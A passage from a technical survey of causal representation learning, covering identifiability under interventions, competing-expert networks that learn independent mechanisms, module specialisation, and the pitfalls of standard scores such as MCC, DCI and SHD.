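| Linear | Sufficiently nonlinear | One soft | Mixed with surrounding parents | Complete | Varici and colleagues |
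| Unrestricted | Linear Gaussian | One perfect | Up to order and scale | Complete | Buchholz and colleagues |
| Unrestricted | Any, two variables | One perfect | Up to order and elementwise maps | Complete | von Kügelgen and colleagues |
| Unrestricted | Any | Two perfect, known pairs | Up to order and elementwise maps | Complete | von Kügelgen and colleagues |
| Unrestricted | Any | Two perfect, unknown pairs | Up to order and elementwise maps | Complete | Varici and colleagues |
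| Unrestricted | Any | Two soft, known pairs | Mixed with surrounding parents | Complete | Jin and Syrgkanis |

Replacing perfect interventions with soft ones therefore loses information about the graph as well as precision about the variables. If a lamp drives a meter and the meter drives a buzzer, a graph that shows only ancestors does not reveal whether the lamp also acts on the buzzer directly. Nonlinear relations help because each parent then affects the score difference in its own way. In a linear Gaussian model, by contrast, every coordinate of the score difference is a combination of the same two functions, however many parents the target has.

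Von Kügelgen and colleagues show why one perfect intervention per variable may not be enough when the decoder is unrestricted. The intervention targets are unknown, so a rival model with an arrow from w1 to w2 might explain the meter's environment as an intervention on w1 and the lamp's environment as an intervention on w2. The ratio of the density in the meter's environment to the density in the undisturbed system would then depend only on w1. An intervention on w2 does not change the distribution of its cause w1, so this ratio would have the same distribution in the undisturbed system and in the lamp's environment.

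For two variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues exclude such a rival with a genericity condition, which requires some function of the ratio to have different averages in the two environments. In our example, the log of the ratio is −2 z1 e2 − 2 z1². Its average is −2 in the undisturbed system and −8 after an intervention raises the lamp's variance to 4, so the condition holds. They argue that the condition should fail only when the original and new mechanisms happen to match in a very special way.

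For more variables, their theorem requires two perfect interventions on each variable, and researchers must know which two datasets share a target. They could know this if they ran the same experiment at two settings. The theorem also assumes that the number of variables is known and that the only independences among them are those the graph implies. It does not require data from the undisturbed system. Varici and colleagues drop the assumption about independences and do not need to know which datasets share a target, but they do need data from the undisturbed system.

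Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the two-variable case by fitting a separate model for each possible graph and assignment of targets. Across 50 simulated systems, the correct model usually had the highest likelihood on new data, and only the correct model recovered the variables with an MCC close to 1. In a test with three variables and a known causal order, one intervention per variable was generally enough to identify the right targets by likelihood. The theorem does not cover this case, but the result suggests that many real systems may need fewer than two interventions per variable.

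They also show that the variables' scales remain arbitrary, so the model cannot predict the exact value of a reading after an intervention. But the strength of an arrow is meaningful if one measures it by how much the distribution changes when the arrow is cut and the child instead receives an independent draw from the parent's distribution. For the lamp and meter, this strength is ½ log 5, or about 0.80, whatever units the two variables are measured in.

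Recovering only the graph sometimes requires weaker assumptions. In *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, Jiang and Aragam (2023) need at most one unknown intervention per latent variable and do not assume that the number of latent variables is known. They study measurement models, in which the pattern of connections between latent variables and measurements limits which changes to the latent variables the decoder can compensate for. According to Varici and colleagues, the method covers a restricted class of graphs and does not recover the latent variables' values.

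### Interventions on several variables at once

Researchers often cannot change one hidden variable at a time. A drug, for example, may affect several proteins. Li, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions*, allow interventions on arbitrary groups of variables. They find that the data still determine an abstraction, a coarser causal model in which a single node may stand for several of the original variables.

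For example, suppose every intervention on the lamp also resets the meter, and their new values may depend on each other. We can then replace the brightness and the reading with any two jointly invertible combinations of them without changing the pictures. The data can show that at least one of them drives the buzzer, but not which one, or whether both do. Li and colleagues study before-and-after pairs, each of which may involve a different unlabelled intervention. Unpaired methods need the data sorted by environment, even if nobody knows what each environment changed.

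Groups can also be an advantage if they overlap in the right way. *Beyond identifiability*, by Lee, Jin and Aragam, shows that the number of environments then has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of latent variables. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The relations among the latent variables are linear, and so is the decoder, with no measurement noise.
- An intervention sets all of its targets to a constant.
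- There are data from the undisturbed system. For any two variables, one environment changes the first and not the second, and another changes the second and not the first.
- The undisturbed system is available under two noise settings, and the ratio of the noise variances in the two settings is different for every variable.
- No latent variable's effect on the measurements is too close to a combination of the other variables' effects.

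The targets can be unknown, and the noise does not have to be Gaussian. Six interventional environments could cover 20 variables if each variable is a target in a different set of three environments. If each environment had only one target, 20 variables would need at least 20 environments.

With a linear decoder, the lamp and meter data are x = b1 z1 + b2 z2, where b1 and b2 are the decoder's columns. Fixing the meter at 0 puts all the data on a line in the direction b1, and fixing the lamp at 0 puts them on a line in the direction b2. With more variables, each environment's data fill the space spanned by the columns of its free variables. Intersecting these spaces isolates one column at a time, and the dimensions of the intersections also reveal which variables each intervention fixes.

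The two noise settings then determine the graph. Suppose the lamp's noise variance changes from 1 to 4 while the meter's stays at 1. Up to scale, z1 and z2 − 2 z1 are the only pair of combinations that is uncorrelated in both settings, and the coefficient of −2 on z1 shows that the arrow runs from z1 to z2.

Lee, Jin and Aragam also bound the error for a finite number of samples, which the identifiability theorems do not. If the decoder and the covariances are well behaved, the typical error in a column of the decoder is at most of the order

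√( r log(pn) / n )

where n is the number of samples, p is the number of measured variables and r is the largest number of latent variables left free in any environment. Halving this bound takes about four times as many samples. They cite earlier work by Acartürk and colleagues on interventions with one target, where the error shrank only as n^(−1/4), so that halving it took about 16 times as many. The method recovers the whole graph with probability at least 1 − 1/(pn) if even the weakest arrow is stronger than a multiple of √( d² log(pn) / n ), where d is the number of latent variables. Detecting arrows half as strong therefore also takes about four times the data, and so does doubling the number of variables.

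These rates leave out constants, so a biologist cannot use them to work out how many cells to measure. The assumptions are also hard to meet in real experiments. Lee, Jin and Aragam have in mind CRISPR experiments that disrupt several genes in each environment, but disrupting a gene does not necessarily hold a whole gene programme constant, and single-cell measurements are noisy.

### Invariance without causes

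In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue that most of these methods identify variables in the same way. Each method assumes that some property of part of the latent vector stays the same across certain datasets, and looks for an encoder that preserves it while retaining the information in the data. In before-and-after pairs, the unaffected variables keep their exact values. In unpaired data, they may keep their distribution or their coordinates of the score. In time series, the rule by which the past determines their present values stays the same. Yao and colleagues derive 30 existing identifiability results as special cases.

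Their theorem requires that the invariance fail for any learned coordinate that also uses other variables. This condition can be violated. When somebody disconnects our meter, the brightness keeps its distribution, but so does z2 − z1, which is Gaussian with variance 2 before and after. An encoder trained only to find a coordinate with the same distribution in these two collections could return either one.

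The invariance in this argument need not come from a causal intervention. In a synthetic test, Yao and colleagues showed that methods designed for interventions can identify variables when the datasets merely share the right distributions. They also improved estimates of treatment effects from real ecological data, which did not fit the assumptions of existing multiview and interventional methods.

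Learning the graph, however, usually requires causal assumptions. Even if some invariance has already identified the lamp's brightness and the meter's reading, an arrow from the meter to the lamp still fits both the undisturbed collection and the one with the meter disconnected, if two mechanisms changed between them. We can prefer the arrow from the lamp to the meter only if we assume that the experimenter changed a single mechanism.

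## Competing experts that learn to undo independent mechanisms

Another line of work also relies on the principle of independent mechanisms, but it tries to give each mechanism its own neural network rather than find latent variables or the arrows between them. Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues developed this approach for pictures in *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2018). Here a mechanism is a transformation of a whole picture, such as a shift to the left or a swap of black and white. Each network, called an expert, learns to undo one transformation.

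The training data consist of a collection of ordinary handwritten digits and a shuffled collection of digits each altered by one of several transformations. The pictures have no labels, which ICM-VAE needs to learn its mechanisms. The number of transformations is unknown, and no altered digit has its original in the first collection. If the altered digits were sorted by transformation, one could train a network on each group. Because they aren't, the experts have to sort the pictures and learn the transformations at the same time.

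### One round of competition

Every expert processes every altered digit x′, and a function c scores how closely each output resembles an ordinary digit. With E1, …, EN for the experts, training maximises

average over x′ of [ max over j of c( Ej(x′) ) ]

Only the best output for each picture counts. If the objective averaged the scores instead, every expert would have to cope with every transformation.

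The score comes from a discriminator D, as in a generative adversarial network. The discriminator trains alongside the experts to score ordinary digits near 1 and the experts' outputs near 0, by maximising

average of log D(x) + average over all experts of log( 1 − D(Ej(x′)) )

Suppose three experts process an image of the digit 3 that has been shifted four pixels to the left, and their outputs score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The second expert wins, so only its weights are updated. The update raises the log of its score, which makes its output for this image look more like an ordinary digit. The discriminator trains on all three outputs with a target score of 0. The score of 0.7 is furthest from that target and causes the largest correction, so the second expert has to keep improving to hold its score.

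The second expert is now slightly better at moving digits to the right, so it is more likely to win the next digit with the same shift and get more practice. If the mechanisms are independent, skill at one transformation should not carry over to the others. Practice at moving digits doesn't help with removing noise, so an expert with a small lead on noisy digits can keep and extend that lead. If skill did carry over, this feedback could lead to one expert winning all the pictures.

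### Independence as description length

Parascandolo and colleagues define independence through Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If x and y are strings that describe two mechanisms, the information they share is

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

The mechanisms are independent if this quantity is zero, up to a constant that depends on the programming language. In that case, the shortest description of both together is as long as their shortest separate descriptions combined.

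No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K in general, and the training objective contains no measure of dependence. The method works better if the mechanisms are already independent. Shifts in different directions are doubtful examples of independent mechanisms, because changing one sign in a program that moves a picture four pixels to the left makes it move the picture to the right. In one run, a single expert handled both the left shift and the diagonal shift down and left until about round 750, when another expert took over one of them. The experts eventually separated, so strict algorithmic independence is apparently not necessary.

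### Why the experts start near the identity map

Before the competition, each expert learns to copy its input. This stage ends when the mean squared error falls below 0.002, or after 500 updates at most. All the experts then return an altered digit almost unchanged, so their scores are nearly equal and small differences decide which one wins. At the start of training, each transformation's pictures are spread almost evenly over the experts.

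With random initial weights, the experts start less evenly matched. One expert may produce slightly more digit-like outputs for most inputs, win most of the pictures, and become so much better that the others can't catch up.

Parascandolo and colleagues compared the identity start with random initial weights, using ten transformations and ten experts. With the identity start, 7 of 10 runs ended with exactly one expert per transformation. In each of the other three, eight experts learned one transformation each, one learned two, and one learned none. With random weights, only one of ten runs was arguably good, and it had this same imperfect pattern. Training for 10,000 rounds instead of 2,000 did not make the random start work.

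### Results with ten transformations

Parascandolo and colleagues altered half of the MNIST training digits and kept the other half as the reference collection. The transformations were four-pixel shifts in eight directions, random noise, and contrast inversion. Each expert was a small convolutional network with five layers.

To check the outputs, the researchers used a classifier already trained on ordinary digits. It recognised about 40% of the altered test digits. After the highest-scoring experts had processed them, its accuracy rose to almost the 99% it reached on clean digits. Most of this improvement came within about 600 rounds, by which point the experts had seen roughly a third of the training pictures once.

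| Change to the set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| 64 reference digits instead of 30,000 | Every expert still specialised, and the classifier reached 96% |
| Six experts | The classifier reached at most 72% |
| Sixteen experts | Six experts won no pictures, and accuracy again matched clean digits |
| Experts with two or four times as many filters | At most two experts learned two transformations each |
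| One network instead of a committee | No network learned to undo more than one transformation |

Parascandolo and colleagues tried single networks of three sizes, the largest with more parameters than the ten experts combined. The networks did well on contrast inversion and poorly on everything else. Lower learning rates for the discriminator and a wider field of view did not help. They leave open whether more careful tuning would help.

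The experts also worked on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets, none of which they had seen in training. Each expert applied its usual correction to these letters, even when a letter had a transformation that the expert had not learned to undo. For example, an expert that moves digits to the right also moved a noisy letter to the right. This is good evidence that the experts had learned operations on pictures and had not memorised digits.

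In another test, the letters underwent three transformations in a row: noise, a shift up and to the left, and contrast inversion. Applying the three matching experts one after another restored them. However, the researchers chose which experts to apply. The training procedure does not select a sequence of experts, because every training picture has undergone only one transformation.

### Choosing the number of experts

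The true number of transformations is unknown, as in most clustering problems. If there are too many experts, some may stay idle, and the user can delete them. Or two experts may split one transformation, for example by handling different styles of digit. To merge them, the user would have to recognize that both undo the same transformation, which requires extra information or inspecting the outputs.

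A shortage of experts is easier to detect, because the scores stay low for many pictures. With six experts, the grouping was still sensible. One expert took the left, up-left and down-left shifts, whose corrections all move the digit to the right. But one fixed correction can't suit all three, so most of the reconstructions were poor.

There are no labels to measure progress, so deciding when to stop training also requires a rule of thumb. Parascandolo and colleagues suggest stopping after a fixed number of rounds, or once the same experts keep winning the same pictures.

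### What a high score leaves open

The discriminator checks only whether an output looks like an ordinary digit, since the original isn't available for comparison. An expert that turned a shifted 3 into a well-formed 7 could therefore score as well as one that restored the 3.

Some errors of this kind would lower the score. If an expert returned the same 7 for every input, that image would be far more common among the outputs than among ordinary digits, and the discriminator would learn to reject it. But an expert that undoes the shift and then exchanges 3s and 7s, which are about equally common in MNIST, has almost the same output distribution as one that only undoes the shift. More generally, if a map g leaves the distribution of ordinary digits unchanged, then undoing a transformation and applying g fits the data as well as undoing the transformation alone. The standard VAE had the same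 problem with rotations of its latent variables.

The classifier test is evidence that such exchanges rarely happened. If an expert had swapped 3s and 7s, the classifier would have given them the wrong labels. The test would not have detected a change in slant or stroke width, which doesn't change the label.

Two features of the networks probably discourage such maps. Each expert starts close to the identity map, which preserves the digit. And with five layers of 3 × 3 filters, each output pixel depends on a patch of only 11 × 11 input pixels, which is large enough to correct a shift of four pixels but too small to cover a whole digit and redraw it as another. Parascandolo and colleagues don't prove that the experts must recover the true inverses.

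Other transformations would be harder to undo. An upside-down 6, for example, looks like a 9, so an expert that left it unchanged would score well. The method also doesn't learn a causal graph. Every picture has the same simple causal structure, with an ordinary digit and one transformation as the causes. Parascandolo and colleagues suggest extending the method to mechanisms that act simultaneously, such as the lighting and the position of a face in a portrait.

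### Orthogonal experts

The competition works only if the discriminator can tell the experts' outputs apart. Mashhadi and Nowaczyk (2023), in *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks*, argue that this is its weak point and force the experts to differ. At one of the later layers, their system takes the activation vectors u1, u2, … of the experts and subtracts from each vector the part that lies along the earlier ones:

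vk = uk − sum over i < k of [ (vi · uk) / (vi · vi) ] vi

If two experts have the activations (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.2), this step changes the second to (0, 0.2), which makes the two almost identical activations orthogonal.

A second addition helps idle experts, those that have won nothing. The program picks the expert whose outputs are most spread out in the discriminator's last hidden layer, since it may be handling several transformations. It then gives the lowest-scoring 30% of that expert's pictures to the idle expert. In a test where one transformation was three times as common as the others, the spread still depended on how many transformations an expert had won, not how many pictures.

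On MNIST, the experts each settled on one transformation about 3.5 times as fast with both additions as without them, averaged over five runs, though each round took about 10% longer. In two of the five runs without the additions, the experts had not settled when the test ended at 200 rounds. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the experts never settled without the additions.

These comparisons may exaggerate the benefit. Parascandolo and colleagues trained for 2,000 rounds, so 200 is a short limit, and the algorithm that Mashhadi and Nowaczyk print has no identity start. However, in their test with shifts of only two pixels, the experts separated with the orthogonal layer and failed to separate without it, even after many more rounds of training, so the benefit there was not only speed.

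To locate the difficulty, Mashhadi and Nowaczyk used the true transformation, instead of the discriminator, to choose the winning expert. The experts then did equally well on small and large shifts. The digit classifier's accuracy was 97.2% without the orthogonal layer and 97.0% with it for one-pixel shifts, and 96.9% and 96.3% for five-pixel shifts. The experts can therefore learn small corrections without enforced diversity. The hard part is deciding which expert should learn from which picture, because a digit that is off by two pixels already looks ordinary.

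The orthogonal layer also has a drawback that these tests do not measure. The fifth expert's output now depends on the activations of the first four, so removing one of them could change what the fifth does. Parascandolo and colleagues wanted experts that people could add, remove and reuse separately. Mashhadi and Nowaczyk defend the exchange of information, arguing that a better idea of "right translation" may call for a different idea of "left translation". Their argument is reasonable for shifts, but the exchange removes some of the independence that motivated the approach.

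### Mixtures of generative models

An expert that undoes a transformation needs a reference collection of untransformed pictures. Locatello, Vincent and colleagues (2018) avoid this requirement in *Competitive Training of Mixtures of Independent Deep Generative Models* by training generators instead. They assume that each data point comes from one of several independent sources and that no two sources produce the same point. Each of K generative models, such as VAEs, is meant to learn to imitate one source.

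Every model has its own discriminator, trained to distinguish real data from that model's samples. If Dj(x) is the ideal probability that x is real, the density of model j at x is proportional to

( 1 − Dj(x) ) / Dj(x)

multiplied by the density of the real data. The real data's density is the same for all models, so it drops out when we compare them. Suppose that Dj(x) is 0.8 for the first model and 0.6 for the second. The ratios are 0.25 and about 0.67, so the second model is more likely to produce x and wins it, if the normalising constants are equal. After this assignment, each model trains on the points it has won. The discriminators decide the assignment but pass no gradients to the generators.

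The procedure generalises k-means, a clustering method that alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of the points assigned to it. Locatello and colleagues prove that the procedure reduces to k-means if each model is a single centre with Gaussian noise.

One model can come to dominate here too. All photographs share edges and textures, so learning from one source also improves a model on the others. To prevent this, every model first trains on a random part of the data. A model that later wins too few data points keeps training on the points it fits best, though its weight in the mixture falls.

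The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The random-subset models have the same networks as the competing models, but their data is unsorted.

| Data | Competing VAEs | VAEs on random subsets | One small VAE | One larger VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 15 competing models | 9.99 | 15.33 | 17.96 | 9.44 |
| CelebA, 5 competing models | 64.55 | 71.90 | – | 67.06 |

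Sorting the data clearly helps small models, but on MNIST one larger VAE was slightly better than all 15 smaller ones together. On CelebA, three small generative adversarial networks were substantially better than one, but with 256 filters the FID was about 24 for both.

The causal interpretation has weak support. On artificial data with three or five separate clusters, each VAE learned one cluster, but with nine clusters some models still covered several. On MNIST, the models grouped digits by shape and style, often putting 3s with 8s. On CelebA, the groups depended largely on hair and background colour. Such groups are easy for a small network to model, but there is no reason to think that each comes from a separate causal process. Locatello and colleagues themselves call recovering sources from a mixture an ill-posed problem, because many different sets of components add up to the same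 distribution.

### Competition inside a recurrent network

In a video, several mechanisms may operate at once, and their relative importance may change over time. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) presents a network for such sequences, made of several modules that each have their own memory and their own rule for updating it. At every time step, the modules compete for access to the input, and only a fixed number gain it.

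The network uses attention to select which modules are active. Each module computes a query vector from its memory, and the network compares the query with key vectors for the parts of the input and for a blank input. This gives each module a set of weights that add up to 1. The modules with the least weight on the blank input become active. Suppose six modules give the blank input weights of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, and four may be active. The first and fifth modules stay idle and keep their memories unchanged. The other four update theirs, and can also read from the memories of all six.

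Here the network must choose modules before their performance is known, and it learns how to choose them using the error on the overall task. In the competition between digit experts, the system instead compares finished outputs and rewards the best one.

In one test, the network received a short sequence of characters, then a long run of blanks, and then had to reproduce the characters. After training with 50 blanks, it made almost no errors with 200. Its test loss was 0.00, compared with 0.54 for a transformer and at least 3.56 for the LSTM, a standard recurrent network. In another test, networks read MNIST digits pixel by pixel. They trained on pictures of 14 × 14 pixels and then had to classify larger ones:

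| Network | 16 × 16 (%) | 19 × 19 (%) | 24 × 24 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six modules, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six modules, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| Six modules, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The best modular network had a large lead on the 19 × 19 pictures with four active modules but no lead with five, so the benefit can depend heavily on this setting. Goyal and colleagues found that a wider range of settings worked on the copying task.

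The network also predicted the motion of bouncing balls better than an LSTM did, including when the number of balls changed after training, and it improved average scores on Atari games. These results show that the design often generalises well, but they are indirect evidence about mechanisms, because a network can predict well without giving each mechanism its own module. A plot from the copying task is more direct evidence, because it shows a different pattern of active modules during the blanks.

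Lei, Nolte and colleagues made this comparison with known mechanisms in *Compete and Compose* (2024). Their system, COMET, predicts how objects will move and learns from several environments with different rules. For each object, every expert makes a prediction with every possible partner object, so five experts and four objects give 20 predictions. Only the expert that made the most accurate prediction learns from the example.

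Lei and colleagues compared COMET with Neural Production Systems, which selects modules by attention and succeeds Goyal and colleagues' network. In simulated particles, traffic and team sports, COMET's experts largely matched the true types of interaction, but the attention-based modules did not. They give a plausible reason. Red particles may repel each other in one environment and attract each other in another, so the current positions alone are not enough to determine which module to use. COMET selects the module by comparing the predictions with what happened next.

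If COMET's experts began competing with random weights, one or two could win nearly all the examples. Lei and colleagues therefore first train every expert on all the examples, which gives the experts similar starting points, much as initializing to the identity does for the digit experts. They also pick the expert with the lowest total error over several time steps, which keeps the choice from switching rapidly back and forth.

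The next state is unavailable when COMET makes a real prediction, so a separate classifier must choose the expert. This classifier needs new training in every environment. With little data from a new environment, COMET predicted particles and traffic better than systems that adjusted all their weights. On team sports, a graph network that processed all the players together was more accurate, because COMET's experts can process only two objects at a time. For the particle and traffic images, the researchers supplied the outline of each object.

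### How often modules specialise

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied specialisation on artificial tasks with known rules. In the simplest task, the network receives two inputs and the number c of a rule, and has to compute

y = αc x1 + βc x2

Each rule has its own coefficients. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models with between 2 and 32 rules and as many modules as rules. They compared a single large network, a modular network that learned which modules to use, one that chose modules using only the rule number, and one in which the researchers assigned each rule to its own module.

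They separate two kinds of failure. Collapse means that some modules go unused, and specialisation is poor if a module's activity says little about the rule. With R modules and p(m) for the share of the work done by module m, one measure of collapse is

1 − R × (smallest p(m))

This is 0 if all modules do equal work and 1 if any module does none. One measure of poor specialisation is

1 − (information shared by module and rule) / log R

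This is 0 if the module reveals the rule exactly and 1 if it reveals nothing. The two measures can differ greatly, as in the weaker runs of Parascandolo and colleagues. With ten equally common transformations, one idle expert and one expert that covers two transformations, collapse is at its maximum of 1, but the specialisation measure is only about 0.06 because a single idle expert is a small failure for the committee as a whole.

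The networks with assigned modules performed best in most comparisons, and their advantage grew with the number of rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment beat the single large network by only a small margin. They also left some modules underused and had others handle a mix of rules, and both problems became worse with more rules. Choosing modules from the rule number alone helped a little. The other networks could represent good solutions, since the network with assigned modules is a special case of them, but ordinary training did not find those solutions.

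These networks learned from the error of a weighted combination of modules rather than from a contest in which one winner takes the whole example. The study is therefore stronger evidence about designs with learned selection, such as that of Goyal and colleagues, than about the digit experts. It also gave the networks unlimited fresh data and the number identifying the rule, neither of which is available in real problems.

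Dividing a network into blocks may do little by itself to make the blocks specialise. Béna and Goodman, in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), varied how densely two halves of a network were connected and gave the network two subtasks. On two of their three measures of specialisation, the halves began to specialise only when structural separation rose above 0.49, out of a maximum of 0.5. At that level, fewer than about 1% of the possible connections between the halves remained. At 0.35, there was little or no specialisation.

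Mittal and colleagues suggested that additional training pressures might help. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) tested two such pressures in image classifiers. They divided a layer into modules and kept only the module with the strongest response active for each picture. One loss term rewards a confident choice of module for each picture, and the other rewards equal use of the modules over many pictures. With two modules, probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for one picture and (0.1, 0.9) for another satisfy both terms. If both pictures give (0.9, 0.1), the choices are just as confident, but the second term penalises the unequal use.

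With four modules and 100 classes of photographs, the method's accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The information the active module gave about the class rose from 0.036 to 0.649, out of a possible 1.39. With 16 modules, the method's accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 51.0% for a network that learned a separate selection rule.

Switching off modules gave a less clear result. In one layer, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the classes that mainly used the missing module and by 11.4 points on the others. This gap of 11.0 points was close to the 10.6 in an ordinary network divided into the same blocks. In the next layer, the gap was 18.2 points with the new method and 6.8 in the ordinary network. The modules matched groups of classes, such as dogs or vehicles, rather than causal mechanisms. Pushing the modules toward equal use could also hinder a search for mechanisms,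 because it would encourage several modules to divide up a very common mechanism.

Tests on blocks of neurons can miss some kinds of structure. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) points out that a module may occupy a set of directions that mix many neurons. Two functions could then use separate directions even though every neuron responds to both, so a low score on a neuron-by-neuron test does not rule out separation.

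### Identifying mechanisms from labelled regimes

Guarantees are easier to obtain if the data are already sorted by mechanism. In *TRACE*, Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026) train one expert on each of several labelled regimes, such as walking and running, to describe periods in which one regime gradually turns into another. The experts do not compete, because the labels decide which recordings each one learns from.

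The latent variables at time t depend on those at the previous step through a matrix W(t), which is a weighted average of the matrices of the pure regimes:

W(t) = α1(t) W1 + … + αK(t) WK

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Halfway from walking to running, the weights for walking and running might both be 0.5. Several mechanisms can therefore act at once, which the digit experts never encountered in training.

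Fan and colleagues prove that, if the regimes differ enough, the latent variables are identifiable up to their order and a separate increasing or decreasing transformation of each. They also bound the error in the estimated weights. Their guarantee that the weights are unique requires at most one more regime than there are latent variables. For example, with a single latent variable and regimes of strength 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a strength of 0.5 could come from the middle regime alone or from an equal mixture of the other two.

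In simulations with eight latent variables, the MCC was 0.96. The estimated weights had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.72 for the best method that assumes sudden switches. On a video of a turning car, the estimated weights had a correlation of 0.96 with the direction of motion, which stood in for the unknown true weights.

A harder simulation had ten regimes, with seven active in a rapidly changing pattern. The correlation fell to 0.46 for the weights but remained at 0.998 for the combined matrix W(t). Many different mixtures of the regimes produced nearly the same matrix, so the model described the system's current behaviour accurately without identifying which mechanisms produced it.

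## What the standard identifiability scores measure

Most of the experiments described so far report at least one of four scores: the MCC, R-squared, DCI disentanglement or the SHD. Joshi and colleagues searched the major machine-learning venues for papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear independent component analysis from 2020 to 2025. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 used the MCC, 9 used R-squared and 2 used DCI. Researchers usually read a high value as a sign that their method recovered the true variables as its theorem promised, but that inference is reliable only under conditions that papers rarely check.

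### The formulas and the classes they can test

Let z1, …, zd be the true variables, or factors, and ẑ1, …, ẑm the learned coordinates, or codes. If m = d, the mean correlation coefficient is

MCC = (1/d) × max over matchings π of Σi | corr( zi, ẑπ(i) ) |

*ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable energy-based models, finds the best matching with a standard assignment algorithm. Without this step, codes with the right variables in the wrong order could score 0. With Pearson correlation, the MCC equals 1 only if the codes are the true variables reordered and rescaled. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also reports a version with Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, so it ignores any increasing or decreasing transformation of a single variable.

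R-squared for one factor is

R²i = 1 − Var( zi − prediction of zi from all the codes ) / Var( zi )

and papers usually average it over the factors. With a linear regression, a perfect score means recovery up to an affine map. With a flexible nonlinear regression, it means only that the codes retain the information, which is the right test for theorems about blocks of variables. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) pairs scores and theorems in this way, with the MCC for single coordinates and R-squared for subspaces. The choice matters in practice. On one dataset in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, the same model had an R-squared of 0.92 and an MCC of 0.36.

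Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced the DCI scores. They train a regression to predict each factor from all the codes and record rij, the importance of code i for predicting factor j. Disentanglement is then

pij = rij / Σk rik

Di = 1 + Σj pij log_d pij

D = Σi wi Di

where the logarithm has base d and wi is code i's share of all the importance. With two factors, a code that matters for only one has Di = 1, a code with a 90:10 split has 0.53, and one with an even split has 0. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, so it is high if a single code carries the factor. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

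Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) prove in *DCI-ES* that if all three scores equal 1 and there are as many codes as factors, each code is an invertible function of one factor. The proof assumes that a code's importance is zero exactly when the regression ignores that code. The disentanglement score alone guarantees less, and it depends on the type of regression used. Eastwood and Williams gave the same β-VAE a score of 0.66 with a sparse linear regression and 0.90 with a random forest.

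The table shows these scores for the lamp and meter, where z2 = 2 z1 + e2. The values assume unlimited data, and both R-squared and DCI use linear regression.

| Learned codes | MCC, Pearson | MCC, Spearman | R-squared | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3 z2, z1), reordered and rescaled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (z1, z2³), transformed separately | 0.89 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| (z1, z2 − 2 z1), the two noises | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.19 |
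| (z1, z2 + z1), mixed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.56 |

The codes (z1, z2³) are disentangled, and DCI with a suitable nonlinear regression would give them a perfect score. The mixed coordinate z2 + z1, which served as the counterexample to ICM-VAE's theorem, barely lowers the MCC.

Papers also use the name MCC for different calculations. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) averages each factor's highest nonlinear R-squared with any single code, and two factors can share a code. Suppose an encoder returns the meter reading and a random number. The reading explains 80% of the variation in brightness, so this score is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. The ordinary MCC is 0.5 because one-to-one matching pairs brightness with the random number.

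### Matching the variables before scoring the graph

For two graphs on the same variables, the structural Hamming distance is

SHD = number of pairs {i, j} whose connection differs

A reversed arrow counts as one error here. Some papers instead count the entries that differ between two adjacency matrices, so a reversed arrow counts as two errors.

The formula matches variables by number, but the numbering of learned variables is arbitrary. Suppose the true graph is the chain lamp → meter → buzzer, numbered 1 → 2 → 3, and a model recovers everything perfectly except that it numbers the meter 1 and the lamp 2. Its graph is then 2 → 1 → 3. Compared by number, the arrow between 1 and 2 is reversed, the arrow from 2 to 3 is missing and there is an extra arrow from 1 to 3. The SHD is therefore 3, which is worse than the 2 that an empty graph would get, although it would be 0 if the variables were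 matched correctly first.

*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) uses the matching that maximises the MCC and then compares the graphs. This ties the graph to the variables' values, but it can select the wrong matching when the variables are strongly correlated. If we swap the perfectly recovered lamp and meter, the average correlation is still 0.89, so moderate noise in the codes could make the wrong matching score higher.

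Other papers, such as *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023), try every matching and keep the one with the best graph score. This may be the only option if a method returns a graph without values for the latent variables, but it can hide errors. Suppose a model identifies all three variables correctly and returns meter → lamp → buzzer. The SHD is 3 with the true matching but 0 with the best-scoring one, because any chain of three variables can be renamed to match any other. Trying every matching hides fewer errors when the graph includes arrows to measured variables, because those variables have fixed names. *Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* (2026) scores only arrows to measured variables.

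The comparison should also match what the theorem guarantees. Reversing the whole chain gives an SHD of 2, even though observational data may not distinguish the two directions. *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (2026) therefore compares each learned graph with the closest graph in the true equivalence class.

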